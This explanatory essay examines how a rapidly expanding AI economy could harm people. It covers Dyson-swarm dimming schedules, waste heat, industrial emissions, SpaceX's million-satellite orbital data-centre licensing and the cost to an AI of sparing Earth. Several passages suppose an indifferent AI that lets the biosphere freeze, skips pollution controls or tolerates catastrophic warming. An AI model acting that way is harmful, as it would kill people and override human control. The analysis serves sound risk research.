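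A gap would also need upkeep, because debris from collisions in the swarm could drift into it. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* warns that a large swarm needs active guidance to stop one collision from setting off many more. *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026) suggests reducing this risk by stacking the orbits in parallel planes so that they do not cross.

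### How much warning would there be?

Armstrong and Sandberg's plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that mine the planet and launch the material into space, where factories turn it into collectors. Those collectors beam power back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight the collectors catch reaches Mercury as usable power, that a tenth of this power goes into launching material, and that half the material is suitable for collectors. Turning material into collectors and moving them into position takes five years.

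On these assumptions, Mercury would be gone in 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass would leave in the last four years. There are five years between mining and placement, so the last collectors would not be in position until about year 36. Without that delay, the Earth's sunlight would hold steady until about year 27, fall by a few per cent in year 28 and vanish by year 31.

Going from one square kilometre to a complete sphere takes about 55 doublings of roughly eight months each. Five years is seven or eight doublings, so less than 1% of the collectors would be in place when the last of Mercury's material left. The energy needed for mining supports this estimate. A finished swarm would deliver enough power to take Mercury apart in under two days, so a swarm that was only half a per cent complete could do it within a year.

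The table shows how quickly Earth would lose sunlight if the collectors were spread evenly around the Sun. The last column uses a doubling time of three weeks as an example of much faster growth.

| Doublings left | Sunlight blocked | Time left at 8 months per doubling | Time left at 3 weeks per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 6 years 8 months | 30 weeks |
| 7 | 0.8% | 4 years 8 months | 21 weeks |
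| 5 | 3% | 3 years 4 months | 15 weeks |
| 3 | 12.5% | 2 years | 9 weeks |
| 2 | 25% | 1 year 4 months | 6 weeks |
| 1 | 50% | 8 months | 3 weeks |
| 0 | 100% | None | None |

Farmers might not notice anything until three or four doublings before the collectors are finished. On Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule, all the material for the remaining collectors would already be in space by then, so stopping the mining would no longer help.

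The doubling time is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) says that almost nobody has worked out how long advanced AIs would need to build something like a Dyson sphere. It identifies only one public analysis with explicit assumptions about AI, in which Damon Binder designs a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour. Binder finds that the system could double in weeks, though an industry that had to move material around the Solar System might be slower.

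Sandberg estimates a wide range of construction times for a swarm of solar collectors in a blog entry posted alongside *The Annihilation Score as Satirical Sociology* (2016), a review of a novel. If energy were the only limit, a builder taking apart an Earth-like planet could finish the swarm in 78 days, with little to see for most of that time. Moving the material into place would add about a year. At the slow end, self-copying factories of about 100 tonnes, which might take 5.6 years to copy themselves, would need nearly four centuries. People would then have about 39 years, rather than months, between the first measurable dimming and darkness, the length of the last seven doublings.

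*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* objects that the 31-year schedule doesn't account for heat. If the Sun's whole output went into Mercury, the surface would reach about 97,000 K, while the most heat-resistant material known melts at about 4,000 K. The plan needs less power than that, since the mining would end with less than 1% of the swarm in place, but the surface would still approach 20,000 K, so the objection holds. The post estimates that Mercury would reach its heat limit about two decades in, and that finishing the job would then take decades to millennia longer. Growth would no longer be exponential, so the dimming would be more gradual.

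A builder could avoid much of this delay by using thinner collectors. Sandberg, crediting the engineer Eric Drexler, notes that a sheet of about 0.78 grams per square metre would stay in place because the pressure of sunlight would balance the Sun's gravity. A complete sphere of such sheets at Mercury's distance would weigh about a ten-thousandth as much as Mercury, or just over 1% of the asteroid belt. The builder could mine many small asteroids at once, and these would shed heat more easily than one planet. Overheating is therefore a good reason to doubt the 31-year schedule, but only a weak reason to expect that building a swarm would be slow.

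Astronomers would detect a swarm of collectors long before farmers noticed any loss of sunlight. Satellites already measure changes of about 0.1% in the Sun's brightness over its eleven-year cycle. Collectors that blocked that much light would have a combined area about 80,000 times the Earth's surface. As they orbited, they would make the Sun flicker, especially if they were few and very large. On Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule, anyone with a small telescope could watch Mercury disappear before the Earth had lost 1% of its sunlight.

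## How could waste heat and industrial emissions on Earth harm people?

An AI economy could overheat the Earth without building anything in space. Machines on the ground give off heat, and the planet has to warm up to radiate it away. Industry on Earth would warm the planet by 6 or 7 K if it used power equal to about one thirty-billionth of the Sun's output, far less than a Dyson swarm would collect.

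### Why used energy ends as heat

A processor turns practically all its electricity into heat as it computes. A gas-fired power station loses around half of its fuel's energy as heat at the plant, and its customers turn the rest into heat when they use the electricity. Operators can use waste heat, for instance to warm nearby homes, but the heat then leaks into the air.

The space around the Earth is nearly empty, so there is no air or water to carry this heat away. The planet can only radiate it as infrared. By the same fourth-power rule that sets a swarm's temperature, extra heat warms the planet until it gives off as much as it takes in:

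T = 255 K × ((P + H) / P)^(1/4)

Here P is the sunlight the Earth absorbs, about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts, and H is the heat people add. T is the emission temperature, the temperature at which a perfectly black surface would radiate as much as the Earth does. With no added heat, T is 255 K (−18 °C). The ground is about 33 K warmer because greenhouse gases hold heat in.

People use about 2 × 10¹³ watts, which warms the planet by roughly a hundredth of a degree. If added heat reached 10% of absorbed sunlight, Earth's emission temperature would rise by 6 K, and the ground would warm by about 7 K if nothing else changed. But melting ice would expose darker ground, and warmer air would hold more water vapour, a greenhouse gas. In climate models, such feedbacks typically double or triple the warming.

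Adding that much heat would take 600 times today's energy use. Energy use would reach that level in about 640 years if it grew 1% a year, in 24 years if it grew 30% a year, and in 9 years if it doubled every year.

### How fast might energy use grow?

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) reports that energy use grew by an average of 2.1% a year between 1964 and 2024. At that rate, the 10% mark is about three centuries away. The faster rates come from forecasts in which AI and robots take over nearly all work, so a shortage of workers no longer limits growth.

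Davidson and Hadshar, in *The Industrial Explosion*, argue that fully automated industry could copy itself about once a year with today's physical technology. The research group Forethought describes a similar estimate by Damon Binder. *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains the method, which uses US data on what each of 398 industries buys from the others, how much equipment each needs and how fast that equipment wears out. These data are used to calculate how fast the economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made.

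Nine years is closer to a minimum than a forecast, because no real economy reinvests everything. Energy use might also grow more slowly than output. And if the robot-run part of industry began at 1% of the whole, it would need almost seven doublings to match the rest. These are good reasons to add some years to that estimate, but not centuries.

### How much heat is too much?

The most detailed recent treatment is *Waste Heat and Habitability*, by the astrobiologists Balbi and Lingam (2025). They studied how long any civilisation on an Earth-like planet could keep increasing its energy use. Their model applies a version of the balance above to the planet's surface. They assume that all the energy used becomes heat, that energy use grows at a constant rate, and that the planet's reflectivity and atmosphere don't change.

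Ecological models suggest that rapid warming of about 6 K could cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide. At 12 K of warming, heat stress could make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for humans and other placental mammals. At an average surface temperature of about 330 K (57 °C), some 42 K above today's, the planet could enter a "moist greenhouse" state, in which it gradually loses its water to space.

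Balbi and Lingam conclude that growth in energy use of about 1% a year would end habitability within roughly 1,000 years of the start of exponential growth, which they put at around 1800 for humanity. The 1,000 years is rounded. With their inputs, 1% growth would reach the 6 K threshold after about 970 years and the moist greenhouse after nearly 1,200. Energy use is already thirty times what it was in 1800, so at that rate less than 1,000 years remain.

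The table applies the same balance to today's energy use. The last row is a limit that Nachtrieb and Smith use, at which the average surface temperature reaches the boiling point of water.

| Surface warming | Added heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Years at 1% growth | Years at 30% growth | Years if use doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 K | 9% | 630 | 24 | 9 |
| 12 K | 18% | 700 | 27 | 10 |
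| 42 K | 72% | 840 | 32 | 12 |
| 85 K | 181% | 930 | 35 | 13 |

Fewer than five doublings of waste heat separate ecological collapse from boiling, so the growth rate matters far more than the exact temperature people can tolerate. Similarly, machines that produced a tenth as much heat for the same work would allow just over three more doublings.

Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018) reached similar results earlier in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications*. They put the 12 K limit at about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ watts and found that energy use would reach it by 2370 at 2% growth and by about 2120 at 7%.

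A model this simple can't predict the climate of a particular region. Balbi and Lingam checked it against a detailed simulation of the heat that industry might add to the United States and western Europe by 2100. Their model gave a warming of 0.36 K, and the simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54 K. Since the model also leaves out feedbacks, it probably underestimates future warming.

The assumption of steady growth is more doubtful. In 1969 the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko, whom Balbi and Lingam quote, warned that at the growth rate of the time, heat from human activity would be comparable to heat from the Sun within two hundred years. His forecast implies that human heat output was growing by about 5% a year, but it has since grown less than half as fast. Balbi and Lingam accept that a civilisation might slow its growth or move its industry into space.

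### Does the source of the energy matter?

Nuclear power produces waste heat, although it avoids carbon dioxide emissions. Uranium in the ground and deuterium (heavy hydrogen) in seawater release almost none of their nuclear energy until someone builds a reactor, so all the energy the reactor releases adds new heat. A typical nuclear plant releases about three units of heat for each unit of electricity.

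Fusion would make the problem worse because a shortage of fuel would no longer limit energy use. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the oceans' deuterium holds 1.58 × 10¹³ exajoules, compared with present energy use of 633 exajoules a year. An economy large enough to warm the ground by 7 K could run on that deuterium for about 40 million years.

Solar power collected on the ground adds less heat, because most of the light would have warmed the Earth anyway. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, a speculative essay by Zhu and Zhu (2026), calls solar and wind power thermodynamically safe because they only redirect existing flows of heat. This is nearly right for wind, but Balbi and Lingam point out that solar panels are dark and absorb light that the ground would otherwise have reflected into space.

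How much solar panels heat the Earth depends on where they are placed. Suppose panels that reflect 10% of sunlight cover desert sand that reflects 35%. The Earth then absorbs an extra 25% of that sunlight. If the panels turn 20% of the sunlight into electricity, each unit of electricity comes with 1.25 units of extra heat, less than half the figure for a nuclear plant. The extra heat would be close to zero if the panels covered dark forest or ocean.

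Even so, an economy running on ground-level solar would hurt people by taking their land well before it overheated them. At 20% efficiency, 600 times today's energy use would need about 300 million square kilometres of panels, twice the Earth's land area. Those panels would shade crops and forests, as a swarm would.

Collecting sunlight in space and beaming the power to Earth removes this limit on area, but it brings in energy that would otherwise have missed the planet. Each unit of beamed power that people use adds a full unit of heat, as with nuclear power, although the energy lost in collecting the light stays in space. A large enough supply could therefore overheat the Earth even if the collectors cast no shade on it.

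### Changes to the air

Balbi and Lingam calculate that today's waste heat amounts to 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, while the greenhouse gases people have added trap about 2.7 watts per square metre. Burning coal releases heat once, and the planet radiates most of it away fairly quickly, but the carbon dioxide it produces traps heat for centuries.

In an economy that runs on fossil fuels, greenhouse gases become dangerous long before waste heat does. If industry grew tenfold with today's mix of fuels, its waste heat would warm the ground by about 0.12 °C in total. Its carbon dioxide would add about 0.17 °C every year, based on the usual estimate of 0.45 °C of warming per trillion tonnes. If industry doubled every year, it would grow tenfold in a little over three years.

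Other pollutants could harm people sooner. Fine particles from burning fuel already kill millions of people a year, and AI's demand for electricity will probably raise emissions of them from power stations, according to Buxton (2026), in *FDTD Model of Noise Pollution from an AI Data Center*. Operators fit filters to power stations largely because governments require it to protect people's health. An indifferent AI wouldn't breathe the air, so it would gain nothing from a filter unless the dust got into its equipment. Chip factories also use fluorinated gases, some of which trap more than ten thousand times as much heat as the same mass of carbon dioxide.

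Running out of oxygen is a much smaller worry. Burning all the coal, oil and gas in Nachtrieb and Smith's inventory would use up about 4% of the oxygen in the atmosphere, which would affect breathing about as much as moving a few hundred metres uphill. The carbon dioxide would have severely damaged the climate long before then.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the risk that by-products of rapid industrialisation would ruin the climate is more plausible and "much more important than the dyson sphere". He was replying to *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post in which Nate Soares argues that an indifferent AI would let the biosphere freeze when it enclosed the Sun. Christiano wrote that an AI developing as fast as it could would wreck the human habitat and incidentally kill a lot of people.

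He did not give his reasons, but the order of events supports his view. A builder needs mines, factories and rockets on Earth before it can take Mercury apart, so the pollution comes first. Pollution also requires no new technology, and it could kill people even if the swarm proved impossible.

He does not predict doom, though. He guessed that keeping the Earth liveable would delay an AI's expansion by about a month, so even a slight preference for human survival might be enough to prevent the damage. An AI economy might also choose clean energy for its own reasons, since solar panels are cheap and need no fuel. But making the first generations of panels, steel and concrete would still cause emissions, and builders in a hurry tend to use whatever power they can get soonest.

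### What data centres emit now

There are already signs of that hurry. Developers in the United States plan to build gas-fired generators at data centres because grid connections are slow, according to the International Energy Agency's 2026 report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The agency expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of such generators by 2030, mostly in the United States. It doubts that this route will always be quicker than waiting for a grid connection, because gas turbines are scarce and a site needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand.

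Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, only about 1.5% of the world's supply. The IEA expects them to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or around 3%, which is growth of about 14% a year. Nachtrieb and Smith warn that AI could push growth in all electricity use to 15% a year, which would shorten the timescale in their model from centuries to decades. Data centres growing at that rate would take a long time to have such an effect because they start from such a small share, and the IEA expects supply bottlenecks to hold back faster growth in the near term. Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company, which is relevant because the paper concludes that growth must eventually leave the Earth.

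Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports figures from the IEA's latest *World Energy Outlook*. Data centres' electricity use would roughly double by 2030, so their emissions per unit of electricity would fall somewhat. By then, gas would supply about 60% of the electricity for large data centres in the United States, coal would supply nearly half for AI data centres in China, and renewables would supply about 70% for data centres in the European Union.

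The IEA's report projects that data-centre emissions will double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of the power sector's total. Evans (2026), in *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification*, reports that the same outlook suggests global carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in 2025, but that the world is on course for at least 2.4 °C of warming this century. Data centres account for very little of this warming.

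Their direct heat matters even less. The heat from the electricity they used in 2025, spread over the planet, would warm it by about 0.00003 °C. Their emissions add more than twice that much warming every year, and it accumulates.

AI could also cut energy use elsewhere. The IEA estimates that known applications could save over 13 exajoules a year by 2035 if companies overcame the obstacles to adopting them. That is nearly four times the electricity it expects data centres to use in 2030. The danger comes from an economy hundreds of times larger than today's, which might grow too quickly for governments to regulate. The energy figures above are not evidence that today's data centres threaten human survival.

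### Would an AI economy stop in time?

An AI economy would have its own reasons to avoid overheating the Earth, and it could move its machines into space to do so. Zhu and Zhu propose using space as a "thermal quarantine zone" to keep the heat from computing away from the biosphere. Balbi and Lingam treat expansion into space as one of the few ways a civilisation could keep growing without ruining its planet.

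Leaving Earth has drawbacks, however. Rockets pollute the air, and machines in a vacuum can cool themselves only by radiating heat. Zhu and Zhu therefore expect large orbital data centres to need radiators covering several square kilometres, whereas builders on Earth can use a river or the wind for cooling. Competing companies or AIs would therefore have little reason to leave early. According to Forethought's summary of Binder's work, competition makes restraint on growth unstable.

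A builder could instead offset the heat by blocking sunlight with reflective particles or a shade in space, which Balbi and Lingam mention as a possibility. But if the added heat equalled 10% of absorbed sunlight, the shade would have to block about a tenth of the Earth's sunlight, which would harm crops.

The other hope is that heat would also harm machines, so an AI would stop for its own sake. Present-day machines do work better when cool. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (2026) cites an industry roadmap for coolant at 30 °C.

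Machines can tolerate much more heat than people can. A person cannot survive for long once a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth reads about 35 °C, because sweat no longer cools the body. Some liquid-cooled servers already accept water at 45 °C, and the chips inside commonly run at 80 °C or more. Experimental circuits made from silicon carbide have worked at about 500 °C. The margin between human and machine limits is therefore around 10 °C for existing cooling systems, and could be hundreds of degrees for machines designed to run hot. Heat also raises the minimum energy needed for computing, but 42 K of warming would raise it by only 15%.

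An AI that protected only its machines might let the Earth warm by 42 K, though 12 K would already be a catastrophe for people. Two doublings of energy use would raise the warming from 12 K to 42 K. The oceans would also delay the warming by years, so a fast-growing economy could already be producing enough heat to eventually pass 42 K by the time the surface had warmed by 12 K.

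## What do the first plans for a million AI satellites show?

Some companies want to move AI computing off the Earth long before waste heat could force them to. On 30 January 2026 SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' radio links, for permission to launch up to a million solar-powered satellites that would serve as data centres. SpaceX called the plan a first step towards a civilisation that can "harness the Sun's full power". The phrase refers to a scale that the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964, on which a Type II civilisation can use all the energy its star gives off, as the FCC explained in its notice on the application.

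A million AI satellites would be a very small first step toward using the Sun's full output. Each satellite would radiate about 100 kilowatts of heat, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026). Even at 120 kilowatts each, a million satellites would use 120 gigawatts, which would have to double more than 50 times to match the Sun's output. The satellites would also cast almost no shade. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) gives their width as 70 to 75 metres. Even if they were all solid squares of that size and crossed in front of the Sun together, they would block less than 0.005% of the Earth's sunlight.

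The constellation, which SpaceX calls Starmind, is still a useful test of who speaks for an unowned commons when AI infrastructure expands, but it tests only institutions run by people. SpaceX needs licences and customers and answers its critics in writing, so its behaviour is poor evidence of what a superintelligence would do.

### Objections and approval

The application drew well over a thousand public comments, many of them about the night sky. The American Astronomical Society ran simulations in which people across much of the globe would see far more satellites than stars for much of the night. SpaceX replied in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) that it aims to keep the satellites fainter than magnitude 7, which is barely visible even under the darkest skies.

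Hainaut (2026) simulates the effect on telescopes in *Large or bright satellite constellations* and says that target may be optimistic for satellites with such large panels and radiators. At magnitude 7, satellite light scattered in the atmosphere would brighten a dark sky by only 0.1% to 0.2%. But scattered light is only part of the problem, and Hainaut concludes that the giant constellations now planned would be devastating for astronomy.

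Rival satellite operators complained that Starmind would crowd them out. SpaceX answered that it wants no exclusive rights to any orbit, and that its satellites would take up only 0.005% of the volume between 500 and 2,000 kilometres up. Its argument is close to Locke's condition that a taker should leave "enough, and as good" for others. But volume understates how much room satellites need, because they cross each other's paths at several kilometres per second. The best orbits for solar power, which follow the line between day and night and stay in almost constant sunlight, are also much scarcer than orbital space in general, and about half of Starmind would go into orbits of this kind.

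The FCC approved the application on 25 November 2026. Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*, gives the deadlines:

| Deadline | Satellites SpaceX must have deployed |
|---|---|
| 25 November 2033 | 1 |
| 25 November 2035 | 10% of the total |
| 25 November 2038 | 50% |
| 25 November 2040 | All |

The FCC sets deadlines like these so that companies don't hold radio frequencies without using them when others could. But the deadlines make it hard for SpaceX to keep its promise to start small, measure the effects on the atmosphere and make changes before scaling up. To stay on schedule, the company would have to add 400,000 satellites between 2035 and 2038 while also replacing old ones.

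The FCC also ruled that any effects on astronomy or the environment are outside its jurisdiction. The American Astronomical Society had argued that the FCC should consider astronomy because no other licensing agency can.

### Does environmental law reach into orbit?

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) of 1970 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions before making them. A review would have forced someone to work out Starmind's likely damage and consider alternatives before the FCC issued a licence. It would not necessarily have stopped the project, because NEPA does not forbid harmful projects.

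Congress amended the law in 2023 to exclude decisions "with effects located entirely outside of the jurisdiction of the United States". SpaceX argues that this covers everything a satellite does in orbit, as well as its departure from orbit. As evidence that orbit is outside the United States, it cites the Outer Space Treaty's rule that no nation may appropriate space. SpaceX is thus using the fact that space is unowned to argue that activity there needs no review. TechFreedom (2025), a technology policy group, supports the same conclusion, arguing that American laws do not apply abroad unless Congress expressly says so. It adds that competition with China in space strengthens the case.

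Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), an advocacy group, focuses on the word "entirely" in its *Reply to Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to comments* (2026). PEER argues that although the satellites would operate in space, their light and pollution would reach the United States. This seems right, because metal from a satellite that burns up over Texas enters American air, wherever the satellite operated.

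In July 2026 DarkSky International, Environment America and PEER asked the FCC to pause all licences for orbital data centres and review them together. Their *Petition to Initiate Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement on Orbital Data Center Applications* (2026), published by the environmental law organisation Earthjustice, lists three rival applications, from Starcloud for up to 88,000 satellites, Blue Origin for 51,600 and Cowboy Space for 20,000. The groups rely on *Kleppe v. Sierra Club*, a 1976 Supreme Court decision that an agency must consider related proposals together if their effects add up.

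They also argue that if the projects were outside American jurisdiction, the FCC could not license them at all. This argument is less convincing, because a country can regulate its own companies abroad, and the test in the 2023 amendment is where the effects occur.

SpaceX could fall back on a stronger argument based on FCC rules from 1986, which presume that satellite licences have no significant environmental effect and require an objector to show why a particular case is different. The FCC relied on this presumption when it licensed SpaceX's second generation of Starlink internet satellites. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2024) upheld that decision after DarkSky challenged it, but the case concerned thousands of satellites, not a million. In 2022, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the FCC for not explaining why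 the presumption was still appropriate for large constellations.

SpaceX's last argument is that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) already reviews rocket launches. It does, and *SpaceX rocket-launching license survives NEPA challenge* (Doyle, 2025) reports that a federal judge found one such review of SpaceX's Starship rocket adequate. PEER replies that the FAA doesn't examine what satellites do in orbit. The FAA's environmental reviews of launches may also end. *FAA and FCC Actions Signal Narrower Reviews for Commercial Space Activities* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) reports that on 30 July 2026 the FAA proposed to waive requirements under 13 environmental laws, including NEPA, for commercial launch licences. If the FAA adopts the rule, the FCC will be leaving launches to an agency that no longer studies their environmental effects.

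Each agency can defend its own position, since courts do overrule regulators who exceed the powers Congress gave them, but no agency has to consider Starmind's effects as a whole. This gap is a political choice that could be reversed. An executive order has told the Commerce Department to design a process for space activities that current rules do not clearly cover, and Congress could give an existing agency the job at any time.

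The FCC does regulate orbital debris, because debris threatens other satellites. But it requires only that each satellite have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a human casualty when it falls, and does not add up the risk across a constellation. With a five-year lifespan, as many as 200,000 Starmind satellites would re-enter every year. If each one only just met the limit, they would kill or injure about 20 people a year. Satellites that burned up completely would not hit anyone, but they would leave more metal in the air.

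### What launches and re-entries do to the air

Soot from rockets can stay in the upper atmosphere for about three years, according to Pultarova (2026) in *SpaceX wants to put 1 million AI satellites in orbit*, whereas rain and wind clear soot from the lower atmosphere within weeks. Rocket soot absorbs sunlight, which warms the air around it and slightly reduces the light that reaches the ground. This is probably why some reports describe it as warming and others as cooling. Gizmodo's *The Satellite Industry Boom Is Driving an Untested Geoengineering Experiment, Scientists Warn* reports that Eloise Marais, an atmospheric chemist at University College London, and her colleagues found that soot from launches has about 500 times the cooling effect of soot from the ground, though the total effect is still minimal compared with the warming from greenhouse gases.

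Re-entry causes different problems. Satellites are mostly aluminium, which burns to form alumina (aluminium oxide). Alumina particles reflect sunlight and speed up reactions that destroy ozone, the gas that protects people from ultraviolet light and the skin cancer it causes. The heat of re-entry makes nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine into nitrogen oxides, which also destroy ozone.

Pultarova reports that each satellite might weigh up to 7.5 tonnes. At that weight, 200,000 re-entries a year would total 1.5 million tonnes of material, far more than the "tens or even hundreds of tons" of metal that the same article mentions.

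Scientists at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration have simulated re-entries of only 10,000 tonnes a year. In their model, atmospheric changes caused by the alumina weakened the spring ozone hole, which would be a benefit. But nobody can safely multiply that result by 150, because larger amounts might have quite different effects.

Marais and her colleague Connor Barker estimated Starmind's emissions in a paper released in November 2026. Tangermann (2026) reports their results in *Putting One Million SpaceX Data Centers in Space Would Be an Environmental Catastrophe, Scientists Warn*. Total emissions from rocket launches would rise to more than 150 times the 2025 level, and nitrogen oxides from re-entry to as much as 150 times. Marais and Barker assume at least 5,000 Starship launches a year, compared with about 330 orbital launches by all countries in 2025. Launch emissions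 would rise by much more than the 15-fold increase in launches because Starship burns roughly ten times as much propellant as the Falcon 9, the rocket SpaceX now uses most.

These estimates cover how much pollution would be released, and the paper does not establish how much ozone would be lost. SpaceX has not disclosed what the satellites will be made of, so Marais and Barker could not estimate the metal pollution. For nitrogen oxides from Starship, they had to rely on earlier work on NASA's Space Shuttle. They want regulators to make companies publish the missing data.

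Pultarova cites a much higher estimate of up to 77,000 launches in total, or about 15,300 a year. The estimates probably differ because they assume different numbers of satellites per rocket. At 15,300 launches a year, each Starship would carry about 13 satellites, which at 7.5 tonnes each would weigh just under 100 tonnes. At 5,000 launches a year, each would have to carry 40 satellites, or 300 tonnes. The lower estimate therefore requires lighter satellites, a more powerful rocket or less frequent replacement. If the higher estimate is right, launch emissions could be around three times what Marais and Barker calculated.

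### Would computing in orbit be cleaner?

SpaceX argues that orbital data centres are the most environmentally responsible way to meet the demand for AI because they would run on sunlight instead of fossil fuels, take up no land and need no water for cooling. The company also says that reusable rockets pollute less per tonne launched. It plans to time some re-entries so that scientists can measure the emissions.

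Running continuously, 120 gigawatts of computing would use about 1,050 terawatt-hours a year, slightly more than the International Energy Agency expects all data centres to use in 2030. Generating this much electricity from gas would emit around 400 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, which solar-powered satellites could avoid.

Whether the launches would cancel out this saving depends mostly on what one counts. Burning the methane in one Starship produces roughly 3,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Andrew Wilson, a space sustainability researcher at Glasgow Caledonian University, told Pultarova that a launch is equivalent to about 76,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. That figure must include much more than the carbon dioxide in the exhaust. The table compares the two.

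| | 5,000 launches a year | 15,300 launches a year |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide from burning the methane | 15 million tonnes | 46 million tonnes |
| Wilson's carbon dioxide equivalent | 380 million tonnes | 1,160 million tonnes |

Orbit would clearly be cleaner than gas on the first measure, as SpaceX says. On Wilson's measure, orbit is about equal to gas at best and could be nearly three times worse. Neither measure includes damage to the ozone layer, and orbit would compare less favourably if the data centres on the ground ran on solar or nuclear power.

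The satellites' own heat hardly matters. Their 120 gigawatts, spread over the Earth's surface, would come to about 0.00024 watts per square metre, less than 1% of today's waste heat, and most of it would radiate into space without reaching the Earth.

SpaceX's offer to monitor the atmosphere is worthwhile, but the company would measure the effects of its own project and decide for itself what changes to make. Aaron Boley, who studies space sustainability at the University of British Columbia, argues that scientists need to understand the effects before anyone launches a million satellites. Soot that stays up for three years would keep affecting the climate after the company found a problem and stopped launching.

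### Selling sunlight at night

Reflect Orbital, an American start-up, wants to put mirrors in orbit and sell reflected sunlight after dark, for example to keep solar farms running. It hopes to have 1,000 satellites by the end of 2028 and 50,000 by 2035. On 9 July 2026 the FCC licensed the company's first test satellite, Earendil-1, for two years.

The satellite's mirror is about 18 metres wide and would orbit 625 kilometres up. Because the Sun appears as a disc rather than a point, the reflected beam would spread to a patch nearly 6 kilometres across. The light would be at most about one eighty-thousandth as strong as direct sunlight, or a few times as bright as a full Moon. A solar farm would need thousands of such mirrors pointing at it to produce much power. The light would also reach anyone else living in the patch, whether they wanted it or not.

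A company can also cause harm by adding light, the opposite of shading the wheat field. People near a solar farm may want darkness that the company can take away, and nobody owns that darkness. Too much light at night disrupts sleep and confuses migrating birds.

More than 1,800 people wrote to the FCC about the satellite. In its *Order and Authorization* (2026), the agency replied that its authority covers the satellite's radio and the debris it might leave, but not the mirror. It added, reasonably, that a single test satellite was unlikely to do the harm that objectors feared, and said it would judge any larger constellation when the company applied for one. It responded to the complaint that the light would trespass on people's property or break local zoning laws by noting that Reflect Orbital was already working with state and local governments.

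The FCC's authority would not change with the size of the constellation, though. If the agency cannot consider how one mirror affects the night, it presumably cannot consider how 50,000 would. By the same reasoning, it could license the radios on a set of collectors large enough to dim the Sun without considering the shadow they would cast.

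## How much would an expanding AI give up by sparing Earth?

An expanding AI that answered to no regulator would leave Earth its sunlight only if it chose to, and that choice would depend partly on how much it had to give up. Both sides of the dispute usually put the loss at less than a billionth of the Sun's output. That figure is correct for a finished Dyson swarm, but it leaves out most of what the AI would give up, including time, since the delay is probably the largest loss.

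### The usual figure

The Sun shines equally in all directions, so by the time its light has travelled a distance d it is spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². A planet of radius R blocks as much of that light as a flat disc with an area of πR². Earth's share is therefore

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)²

Earth has a radius of 6,370 kilometres and is 149.6 million kilometres from the Sun, so it intercepts 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, or one part in 2.2 billion. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, of which Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, nearly 9,000 times the power people use today.

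Keeping people alive could take much less power than Earth now gets from sunlight. Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies run on 800 gigawatts, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output. Growing their food under lamps would take about a hundred times as much power, which is still about 1/2,000 of the sunlight Earth gets.

An AI that didn't mind where or how people lived could keep them alive while giving up far less than the usual figure of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. To leave Earth its natural sunlight, it would have to give up at least that much, and probably more.

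### Leaving a gap in the swarm

The usual figure is based on the assumption that the builder loses only the light that lands on Earth. A real gap would let out more light because the Sun is a disc, not a point. The estimates below are rough geometric calculations, not figures from a published design.

A complete shell of collectors at 0.5 AU, halfway between the Sun and Earth, would need a gap large enough for people on Earth to see the whole solar disc if they were to keep full daylight. The Sun is 1.39 million kilometres wide and Earth about 12,700, so the gap would have to be about 700,000 kilometres wide. It would let through about 5 × 10⁻⁶ of the Sun's output, about 12,000 times the usual figure.

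Almost all of this light would miss Earth, since each part of the Sun shines through the gap at a slightly different angle. The beam would be 2.8 million kilometres wide at Earth's distance. A builder with collectors farther out could catch the stray light, which would bring its loss back down to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output.

The gap would also have to follow Earth around the Sun. The collectors could not avoid Earth's orbital plane, because every free orbit lies in a plane that passes through the Sun and so either crosses Earth's plane twice per circuit or lies within it. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement adds that collectors closer to the Sun must travel faster than Earth. At 0.5 AU they would complete an orbit in 129 days, so different collectors would keep arriving at the gap.

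The builder could time the orbits so that no collector passes between Earth and the Sun, or it could turn each one edge-on as it passes. Turning them would lose little energy. Each pass would take a few hours, but most collectors would rarely make one, so in an evenly spread swarm they would spend an average of about three minutes a year edge-on.

A cruder method is to turn every collector edge-on whenever it crosses Earth's orbital plane, wherever Earth is. This would leave a permanently clear band around the Sun. If the Sun were a point, the band would take up 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere. To keep the Sun's whole disc visible from Earth, with the collectors at 0.5 AU, the band would have to take up nearly 0.5%.

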